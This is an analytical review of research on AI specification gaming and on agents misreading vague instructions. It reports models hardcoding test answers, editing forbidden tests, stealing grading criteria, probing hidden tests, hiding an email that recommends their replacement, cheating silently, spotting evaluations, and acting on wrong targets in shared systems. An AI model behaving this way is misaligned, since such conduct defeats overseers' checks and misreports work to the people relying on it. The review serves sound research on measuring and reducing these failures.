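The lists also don't count the tasks on which no gaming occurred. Sixty cases would mean a rate of 10% if they came from 600 experiments, and 0.1% if they came from 60,000. Comparisons between kinds of task have the same problem. Six of 62 entries involve scores learned from people. Assuming every case of gaming was reported, experiments with such scores produced gaming about twice as often as the rest if they made up 5% of all relevant experiments, but less than half as often if they made up 20%. The list alone therefore can't show whether machine scores are riskier.

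The list also reflects which fields researchers worked in. About 25 of the 62 entries come from games, which researchers used heavily for reinforcement learning because games have built-in scores. Few people were training systems on requests such as "make this letter kinder", so the rarity of those tasks on the list is not evidence that systems do them without gaming the objective.

Researchers don't report every case either. Lehman and colleagues say that people in digital evolution usually treat gaming as a nuisance, fix the fitness function and publish only the final experiment. They suspect that selecting for something other than what the researcher wanted is the most common surprise in their field, but they had no survey to measure it. Publicity increases reporting. An update to *Specification gaming examples in AI* says the list received a number of new submissions after a burst of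 attention. A funny video is also easier to notice and share than a small distortion in a score.

The quality of the evidence varies. Some entries cite published papers, but the vacuum cleaner example comes from a social media post by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, and it is missing from the later copy of the list. Another entry rests on a comment on the website Hacker News. A third describes a reappearing key in the game Montezuma's Revenge as a flaw but acknowledges that it may be an intentional feature. Such cases can illustrate how gaming works, but they would be weak data for estimating how often it happens.

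Krakovna's list contains almost no misreadings because they fall outside its criteria for inclusion. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a related failure in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its specification was correct, and Krakovna's spreadsheet links to a separate list of such cases. An agent that deletes the wrong "old branch" after a vague instruction would fit neither list.

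That rule may have loosened. Nine entries appear only in the later copy, and six of them concern language models. One covers Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted that 16 December 2022 was in the future. Another covers Galactica, a model from Meta that made up scientific papers. The Bing entry lists the flawed objective as predicting the most likely next word, but it doesn't explain how the chatbot's mistake would improve its score on that objective. Both cases look more like capability failures than gaming.

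### What an incident database records

The AI Incident Database collects a broader range of failures than Krakovna's list. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Both misreading and gaming can qualify, so the database avoids the most obvious bias of Krakovna's list, but failures that nobody connects with harm are less likely to appear in it.

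This database also includes the boat race, as *Incident 65*. The record lists AI as the cause, places the event after deployment and marks the intent as "unintentional". That label means the outcome was unexpected, and doesn't indicate whether the system understood what people wanted. An older version of the record lists the system's functions as "Perception, Cognition, Action". None of these entries identifies the scoring rule or the fact it left out, so a coder has to read the OpenAI post attached to the record to find them.

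Most incidents have no such first-hand account. The AI Incident Database's closest equivalent to the coding above is *GMF*, a scheme that labels a system's goals, methods and failures. "Goal" here means a use such as face recognition or autonomous driving, which is much less specific than what a person wanted on one occasion. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, say that these goals are nearly always known, but that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of a failure. In their first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, annotators marked 51% of the labels as only "potential". The most common confirmed cause listed today is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. This label could apply to a self-driving car that fails to recognise an unusual obstacle, and it does not record whether a proxy or unstated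 wishes were involved.

Larger classification projects are possible. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classifies 499 publicly reported incidents by the harm, the underlying failure and the people affected. But its percentages describe only reported incidents, so the count of tasks without failures is still missing. Sidhu and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Contributors to the AI Incident Database also haven't applied any of its several classification schemes to every record.

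Most incidents in the database therefore can't be coded in the same way. A usable record would include the exact instruction, any score the system received and the information available to it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving some of this, including users' interactions with the system, agents' actions and changes to task specifications. They also warn that such logs raise privacy concerns and that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context users provide. A coder may need that information when a request depends on human context.

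## Experiments on tasks with a score that can be gamed

Unlike the compilers of catalogues, experimenters choose the tasks in advance and count every attempt, so they can measure how often a model games the score. Their results can show what makes gaming more likely once there is a score, and whether a clean objective is enough. Because nearly all the tasks have a score, the experiments leave open whether dense tasks mostly produce misreadings.

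### One model on two sets of tasks

In 2025, METR tested an early version of o3 on two collections of tasks. HCAST covers a range of software work, while RE-Bench contains problems in AI research, such as speeding up a program that trains a language model. o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on HCAST. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, and Gabor and colleagues give METR's figure as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the score in every run.

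Programs score the tasks in both collections, so having a checkable objective can't explain the difference. METR suggests that showing o3 the entire scoring function on RE-Bench made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of bypassing it into the model's context. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) for the two collections. The comparison can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

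METR also searched for gaming differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so none can be suspiciously high, and METR instead had a language model flag suspicious runs for staff to check. The more thorough search on RE-Bench probably inflated the ratio of the two gaming rates, but only somewhat. The rates would be equal only if METR had missed about 98% of the gaming on HCAST. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, the methods together found five cases, of which the language model missed one.

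### Tests that disagree with the task

*EvilGenie* compares tasks that are more alike. All its problems come from the hard section of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and each agent had ten minutes per problem. Gabor and colleagues call the nine problems with faulty tests ambiguous and the other 145 unambiguous. In one ambiguous problem, the agent must find any pair of numbers that meets a condition. When the input is 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) qualifies, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1). No agent could work out 20250126 from the problem, so the practical way to pass was to copy the stored answer.

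| Agent | Hardcoded answers, 145 unambiguous problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 (22%) |

These figures come from the study's November 2025 version, which Gabor and colleagues have since revised. With only nine ambiguous problems, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 44% figure runs from about 19% to 73%. The grouping may also be slightly biased. GPT-5 identified seven of the ambiguous problems, and the researchers added the other two while reviewing the agents' runs, when a hardcoded answer might have drawn their attention to a faulty test. In the worst case, all three agents hardcoded both of those problems. Moving the two to the other group would then shrink the contrast a lot but not remove it, leaving 3 hardcoded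 solutions in 21 attempts (14%) on ambiguous problems and 10 in 441 (2%) on the rest.

The ratio between Claude's gaming rates on ambiguous and unambiguous problems also depends on what counts as gaming. Claude wrote programs that return a fixed guess for large inputs on 21% of the unambiguous problems. If these programs count, its gaming rate is 56% on ambiguous problems and 23% on unambiguous ones, a much smaller ratio than if they don't.

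In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created the conflict between test and task. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, where the task is to fix real software projects, and used a language model to alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, a test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers for the same input. They told agents in the prompt to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions or exploiting the tests.

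GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Both sets are impossible to pass honestly, so impossibility alone doesn't produce gaming. Agents had more tools on SWE-bench, but this probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Gabor and colleagues note that GPT-5's pass rate on the altered LiveCodeBench problems stayed around zero when it had the fuller set of tools.

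Another possible reason is that the descriptions differ in how clearly they settle the right answer. A contest problem defines the correct output for every input, so a wrong test plainly contradicts it. A bug report leaves more open, and an agent might mistake a strange expected value for a requirement the report omitted, in which case some of the 76% would be misreadings. GPT-5's rate did fall to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where no such reading is possible, but those tests are also harder to game. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that detected the particular test. A model that thought the expected value was a real requirement would more naturally have changed the program's general behaviour, so misreading probably explains only part of the rate.

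Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a wrong test can be right when nobody has forbidden it. Here the prompt forbade editing the tests, so these edits at least violated a constraint. Whether they were also gaming depends on why the model made them.

Tests can also pass work that should fail. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not merge about half of recent agents' SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. An agent making an honest attempt could produce such a solution because it lacked skill or didn't know the maintainers' standards.

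### Visible tests and honest alternatives

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents on SWE-bench reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised particular tests.

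This shows, as expected, that an agent needs access to the tests to use these exploits, since it can't match a wrong answer it has never seen. It doesn't show whether seeing the scoring code also makes a model more inclined to cheat, as METR suggested. A better test of that idea would let the model see scoring code that has no usable flaw and count its attempts to get around it.

Hiding tests may also do less to prevent gaming by newer models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

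Instructions can matter as much as access. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests without modifying them, while the strictest told it to stop and explain any faulty test. From the loosest prompt to the strictest, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%. Leaving out the request to pass all tests made little difference by itself, so the models weren't cheating just because the prompt asked for a perfect score. The prompt mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

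GPT-5 hardcoded answers to 44% of the ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* but almost none of the altered LiveCodeBench problems in *ImpossibleBench*. Gabor and colleagues propose that models are more willing to hardcode a valid answer than a wrong one, which may explain the difference. But *ImpossibleBench* used its strictest prompt for the main results, and a loose prompt on similar problems produced more cheating than *EvilGenie* found. The difference between the two studies is therefore weak evidence about which kind of faulty test leads to more cheating.

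Some models game the score less when they have an honest alternative, such as asking for help or giving up. When agents on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks could end the attempt by asking for human help, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models give up on impossible tasks, gaming fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed level or rose slightly for the others. The lack of an honest alternative therefore predicts gaming much better for some models than for others.

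### Difficulty and ability

The effect of difficulty is harder to isolate, partly because of how researchers count gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues inserted one wrong test into easy and hard contest problems and found more gaming on the easy ones. They counted a program as gaming only if it passed every test, including the wrong one. On a hard problem, a model may hardcode the wrong answer but fail the correct tests, so its program isn't counted. Models may therefore try to game hard problems no less often but succeed less often.

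Repeated failure seems to increase gaming a little. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. On average across models, the feedback raised the honest pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

Results from 2026 suggest a stronger effect on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks agents to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The model tried elaborate ways of stealing the grading criteria. Rogero also describes another benchmark where models that don't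 game the standard tasks may start gaming again on harder versions.

METR's 2026 assessment also found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did much worse on hard-to-check tasks that required strategic judgment or modeling an adversary. This finding is about ability, so it doesn't show that agents game hard-to-check tasks less. If anything, an agent that can't do the work has more to gain by appearing to do it.

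A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. A more capable model needs exploits less often but is also better at finding them, and the evidence is mixed on which effect is larger. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a coding tool company, in which more capable models generally gamed more, except for GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found more gaming in more capable models, except for Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less. Gabor and colleagues saw gaming decline in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but warn that on a fixed benchmark this could mean gaming has moved to harder tasks. A fairer comparison would choose tasks for each model so that all models have the same honest success rate.

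More reasoning hasn't reliably reduced gaming either. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at different levels of reasoning effort gamed more at high effort than at low effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level. Every model gamed less with extra reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales setting, extra reasoning reduced gaming in the Claude models but increased it in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

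### Gaming outside programming

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where clean scores are common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which they class as non-coding.

| Setting | What counts as gaming | What honest behaviour costs |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, easy and hard (two coding settings) | Passing every test, including a wrong one | A failed test |
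| Data entry (coding) | Inventing an answer for a task whose file is empty | A missing or incorrectly marked entry |
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link more often from angry customers | A lower average rating |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant | Possible replacement |
| Sales | Logging invalid sales | A missed quota |
| Multiple choice with the scoring revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader will reward | Lost points |
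| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a harmful action that earns a high reward | Lost reward |

Every frontier model in the study gamed the score at least occasionally in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Averaged across models, gaming was most common on the easy contest problems, in sales and on the multiple-choice questions that revealed the scoring. The sales and multiple-choice settings don't involve code, so gaming isn't limited to programming.

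This doesn't yet show that dense tasks lead to gaming. A sales quota is a number, and a multiple-choice question has a definite right answer. The customer-service setting, where tact could also lead an agent to withhold the link, probably depends most on human convention, but it wasn't among the three settings with the most gaming. The suite also can't show how much it matters whether a model can succeed honestly, since honest behaviour carries a disadvantage in every setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed ambiguities in some settings. They argue that these are unlikely to explain most of the results, because in most settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming and so presumably recognised the right behaviour.

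### Does gaming follow the training?

If a model learns to exploit the automatic checks in its training on mathematics and code, it may later do the same on any task that looks similar. The model would then game clean tasks because of what it practised in training, and the structure of the task might matter little. METR notes that its evaluations are probably closer to the environments where models learn to get high scores than to those where they learn to follow instructions.

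Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models to test how training affects gaming. In three pairs, reinforcement learning had turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model, as with DeepSeek V3 and R1. In the fourth, from the OLMo family, the starting model had already learned from examples of reasoning. The later model gamed more in every pair. The increases ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, and DeepSeek's was 56%.

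The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits the training explanation, since all the models had trained on mathematics and code. But relative increases exaggerate changes from a low starting point. If gaming rose from 5% to 20% on coding tasks and from 40% to 57% on the others, the relative increases would be about 300% and 43%, but the rises would be 15 and 17 percentage points. The coding rates may have started low partly because the earlier models weren't good enough to exploit the tasks. In data entry, for example, some made too little progress to have a chance to game the task.

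*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* provides a more direct test, because the researchers trained the models themselves. In one of the study's small games, an agent moves around a map where taking a shortcut lowers the visible reward only if a supervisor is present, but always lowers a hidden score. After training on the visible reward, the largest of four Qwen2.5 models scored about 40 on it, close to the maximum, but only about 25 on the hidden score. Before training, all four had scored close to the minimum, with no such gap. The study shows that optimising a flawed reward can create gaming even when the task involves no code. It doesn't show that the gaming spreads to other tasks, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same games.

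The same study also tested larger models without training them on the games, and those results are harder to interpret. The prompts described the map and the available moves but not the goal, the reward or the safety rule. In a simplified boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. This earned a visible score of 9.4, less than the 24.1 Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps, so GPT-5-mini may have misunderstood the game. A different Qwen model scored −9 on the hidden measure with no stated goal and 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The missing goal therefore accounts for much of that model's failure, although Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without being told the goal.

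Misunderstanding could also look like good behaviour. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score because it didn't avoid the tile that could switch it off. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. After being shut down on the tile, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A researcher who looked only at the hidden score would have wrongly thought that the model accepted shutdown.

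Other evidence supports the training explanation. Rogero cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave o3 conflicting beliefs about what people and the grading algorithm preferred. The model favoured the grader's preference more as its training progressed. Rogero also cites an Anthropic study in which learning to game the reward led a model to other bad behaviour, such as deception. Training on human feedback then removed that behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

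METR paid human testers for high scores on its tasks, yet it knows of only one who gamed a task the way models do. This suggests that an exploitable score and a reason to maximise it aren't enough to cause specification gaming. The comparison with models is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

But training can't be the whole explanation. The ambiguous and unambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* come from the same collection, and GPT-5 had the same training when it attempted both. Allowing for the small sample, the gap between its rates of 44% and 0.7% must come from some difference between the problems. The effect of prompts in *ImpossibleBench* can't come from a difference in training either.

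Most plausibly, training affects how readily a model pursues a score, while the task and the instructions determine whether gaming raises the score and whether there is an honest alternative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether their models had learned particular exploits in training or had become more prone to gaming through reasoning training in general. If developers train models on a wider range of agent work, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect, gaming could become more common outside coding even if the tasks stay the same, and a predictor fitted to today's models would then fail.

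### Newer models

The controlled comparisons mostly involve models released in 2024 and 2025, such as o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which newer models have replaced. Their rates of gaming are a poor guide to current systems, though the differences between tasks may hold for longer. Most results for models released in 2026 come from capability tests in which researchers also watched for cheating.

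GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard scaffolding. METR counts as cheating both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because the exclusion left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

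AISI, the UK government's AI safety institute, found that every model it checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%.

Purpose-built experiments are also less reliable with newer models. In November 2026, METR described a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A low gaming rate in an experiment with an obvious loophole may therefore mean that the model recognised that it was in an experiment. Ordinary capability tests are less affected by this problem, but they weren't built to vary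 one task feature at a time.

Coding benchmarks can also rest on an unstated assumption about intent. Rogero reports that Cursor had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one in 63% of the successful runs. This is gaming if the benchmark is meant to measure skill, but a developer who just wanted the bug fixed might be glad that the agent had found an existing fix. The code and the tests could be identical in both cases, with only the person's purpose differing. Even a task with a clean, automatic check can therefore depend on human context if nobody tells the agent what the check is for.

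## Experiments on incomplete and explicit instructions

Researchers study gaming by varying how they check a task, but they can study misreading by removing information from the instruction while keeping the task, the tools and the correct outcome fixed. If an agent succeeds with the full instruction but acts on the wrong object when the instruction is vaguer, a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

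### Vaguer instructions for the same task

Ji and colleagues used this design for UnderSpecBench, their July 2026 benchmark of software-operations tasks. Each of its 69 task families is based on a documented accident, a security flaw or a tool's known behaviour. For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and then made it vaguer along three axes.

*Intent clarity* has four levels, from a plainly stated action to wording that leaves the action and its setting unclear. *Target certainty* also has four, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the stale config". *Blast radius* has two levels. A mistake either stays in a contained development area or spreads through a shared or production system and can't be undone. Combining the levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

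Every version starts from the same files and services in a sealed container, where the agent can act without anyone's approval. Afterwards, a program compares the changes with two hidden lists, one of the objects the agent should change and one of everything it should leave alone. A run is a *safe success* if the agent did what was intended and nothing more. It has a *wrong target* if the agent acted on an object other than the intended one, and *excess scope* if the action went further than necessary. The table gives the results at the clearest and vaguest levels of each axis, averaged over the other two axes. The last three rows count only runs in which the agent acted.

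| | Target: unique name → vaguest phrase | Intent: clearest → vaguest | Blast radius: contained → shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% → 59.5% | 72.3% → 58.5% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| Safe success | 67.9% → 8.6% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 42.4% → 43.0% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 37.3% → 37.6% |
| Excess scope | 31.4% → 87.0% | 47.3% → 66.3% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

A vague target did by far the most harm. Agents also acted less often when the target was vague, so the rates compare slightly different sets of runs, but this hardly matters because wrong targets still rose from about 7% to about 45% of all runs. Vague intent did less harm. Ji and colleagues explain that agents can often work out what to do when only one object fits.

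The figures for excess scope need more caution. Acting on an object that belongs to someone else can count as both a wrong target and excess scope. For one agent, nearly nine in ten wrong-target runs also counted as excess scope, so the two measures are far from independent. The rate of excess scope was also between 14% and 38% in seven of the nine task areas, but 60% in deployment and traffic control and 77% in infrastructure. In those two areas, changing a shared setting affects more than the named object. An agent that doesn't foresee this makes a technical mistake, which is closer to a capability failure than to a misreading.

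Blast radius had almost no effect on whether agents acted. By the value-of-information argument, asking a question should be more worthwhile when the possible loss is larger, yet agents acted about as often when a mistake could damage a shared system as when the consequences were contained. They refused in 1.0% of runs with serious consequences and 0.5% of runs with contained ones. The comparison has only two levels, so a starker warning might have had more effect.

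### The violation rate and the choice of agent

Ji and colleagues' headline result is that agents crossed at least one boundary, meaning a wrong target, excess scope or both, in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but only the introduction's narrower definition fits the detailed results. Across all runs, the share was 27.0–46.3%. Which agent has the highest rate also depends on the denominator.

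| Scaffolding and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
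| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek crossed the most boundaries because it nearly always acted. Its individual actions were no worse than those of the other agents, and it had the most safe successes.

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's Codex scaffolding as in OpenCode, but it crossed boundaries equally often in both. Safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and unfinished plans more than wrong actions. Asking more often doesn't guarantee fewer misreadings, because the agent has to ask in the right cases.

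Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intent became vaguer. Claude Code asked in 63% of runs at the third level of vagueness about intent and in 50% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a vague purpose gives it less to ask about.

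These results are strong evidence that a vague target causes misreadings. They don't show that vagueness changes the mix of misreading and gaming, because the agents had no score to game. The rates may not carry over to real teams, where an agent might find the answer in old messages or have to get approval first. The models were also much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026.

### Ambiguous and missing information

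AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests newer models on a wider range of work. Its 48 tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each task has seven versions of its instruction, one full and six incomplete. The researchers ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four kinds of scaffolding, for a total of 20,160 runs.

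In one task, the full instruction asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location. "Context" in the table below means information such as which data source to use. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate of what answers would have added.

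| Instruction | Completed the task | Obeyed all constraints | Did both | Asked a question | Estimated gain in doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
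| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

An agent can have a low completion rate without often misreading instructions, because it can't reliably deliver a result that nobody has described, and stopping to ask also counts as not finishing. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, GLM-5.3 in Codex. When the goal was ambiguous, this agent used tools meant for a different goal in 73% of runs, compared with 5% when the instruction was complete. When the goal was missing, it did so in only 27% of runs, and in 72% it never took the final action.

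Removing more information therefore led to fewer attempts at the wrong goal and more unfinished work. If this holds for other agents, misreadings may be most common at moderate human context density, where an instruction contains enough information to suggest an answer but not enough to settle it. However, the tool calls are an imperfect sign of misreading, because the agent still completed the intended task in 17 of the 59 ambiguous runs where it used a tool for another goal.

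The zero for missing constraints is weak evidence about the agents' judgment. In the scheduling task, the full instruction bans access to protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that the profiles contain private information. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings, then tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens a profile has followed this instruction, but the scoring program still records a violation.

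The effect of scaffolding depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-v4-Pro's average success on incomplete instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two GPT models did best with full instructions and worst with incomplete ones. Agents asked questions in 27% of runs with NullClaw, compared with 9–11% with the other scaffolds. Researchers who test only one agent could easily attribute an effect of its scaffolding to the task.

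### How much answers help

To estimate the value of the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the full instruction. This assumes that the user supplies everything missing and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking, so the estimates are probably too high.

The gain was largest for missing goals, where the gap is obvious. When a constraint was missing, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, although asking would have turned about 65% of those runs from failures into successes. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that one exists. Alice made the same kind of omission when she forgot about lava.

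*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measured the effect of actually answering a model's questions. GPT-5 rewrote reports of real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, leaving out some information. One model then asked questions before a separate coding agent started work, and GPT-5 played the user, answering from the original report.

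| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the original report | 0 | 41.6% |

According to the paper, the trained model reached 88% of the performance possible with the original report. That figure overstates how much the questions helped, because the agent reached 54% of that performance without asking anything. Missing information lowered performance by 19.2 points, and the trained model's questions recovered 14.4 of them, or 75%.

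The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. The researchers rewarded the small model for asking questions that the user could answer and that concerned the most useful information. When they dropped the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions per problem, but the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that is also meant to limit the burden on developers. It looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and uses each reply to choose the next question or stop.

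These gains include more than corrected misreadings, because an answer can also help an agent do the job without changing its view of what the user wants. For example, an agent that hasn't seen the error message from a crash may know that the user wants the crash fixed but be unable to find the cause. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how strongly each kind of information predicted success. Error information, such as that message, had an importance score of 0.18, while the expected behaviour had 0.06. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order could be wrong.

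### Complete and explicit instructions

Complete instructions don't prevent every failure of this kind. Developers complain that agents ignore stated constraints, and benchmarks reproduce the problem. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 software projects. The user adds to each project over about seven turns, and about 13 explicit constraints apply at each turn. Each model met between 61% and 80% of the constraints, and compliance varied widely by type of constraint.

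| Type of constraint | Example | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| File encoding | Save every code file in the UTF-8 format | Near-perfect |
| File path | Use absolute file paths in code | Near-perfect |
| Quantity | Write exactly four comment lines in every code file | Low |
| Naming | Join the words of function names with underscores | Low |
| Programming approach | Add no error handling for impossible situations | Low |
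| Coordination of steps | Run independent tool calls in parallel as much as possible | Low |

Some of the difficult rules leave room for interpretation. Two competent programmers could disagree about which situations are impossible, so an agent that breaks the rule about them may have misread it. But models also often failed to follow rules about quantities, and "exactly four comment lines" leaves little to misread. An agent may lose count as it edits several files, which would be a capability failure.

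Gaming is also a poor explanation for the violations, because the instructions gave the agents no score they could raise by writing five comment lines instead of four. Some violations can save effort, such as skipping a required backup, but many do not.

Several results suggest that agents lose track of rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 82% of constraints in the first two turns and 58% in turns nine and ten. Models also did worse when the user replaced an earlier rule than when the user added a new one, perhaps because the old rule was still in the conversation. Compliance declined less over time for rules in a project file than for rules in the user's messages. Misreading would not easily explain why an agent obeyed a rule at first and broke it later, when neither the wording nor the intent had changed.

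Wen and colleagues also report that most models obeyed every constraint in fewer than 10% of turns. The best model, GLM-5.2, did so in 13%. These low rates mostly follow from the average rates for individual constraints. If a model meets each of 13 constraints 80% of the time, independently, it will meet all 13 about 5% of the time.

Agents' default behaviour is another likely cause. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran coding tasks without certain rules to see whether agents' defaults went against them, and classified other rules by judgment. They then tested how well 12 models followed the rules. Average accuracy was 78% across all rules and 72% on those that opposed a default, and every model showed a gap. About half of all the rules opposed a default, so this comparison understates the effect. The averages imply that models broke roughly 28% of these rules and 16% of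 the others. Another language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, so the exact rates are less certain than the finding that models follow rules less often when they oppose a default.

An assigned role can also conflict with explicit instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) tested models on the same checkable constraints with and without a persona, such as an expert in a field, and found that the persona reduced compliance with some constraints. The study attributes this to a conflict between an expert's detailed, explanatory style and strict limits, rather than simply to the models failing to understand the limits.

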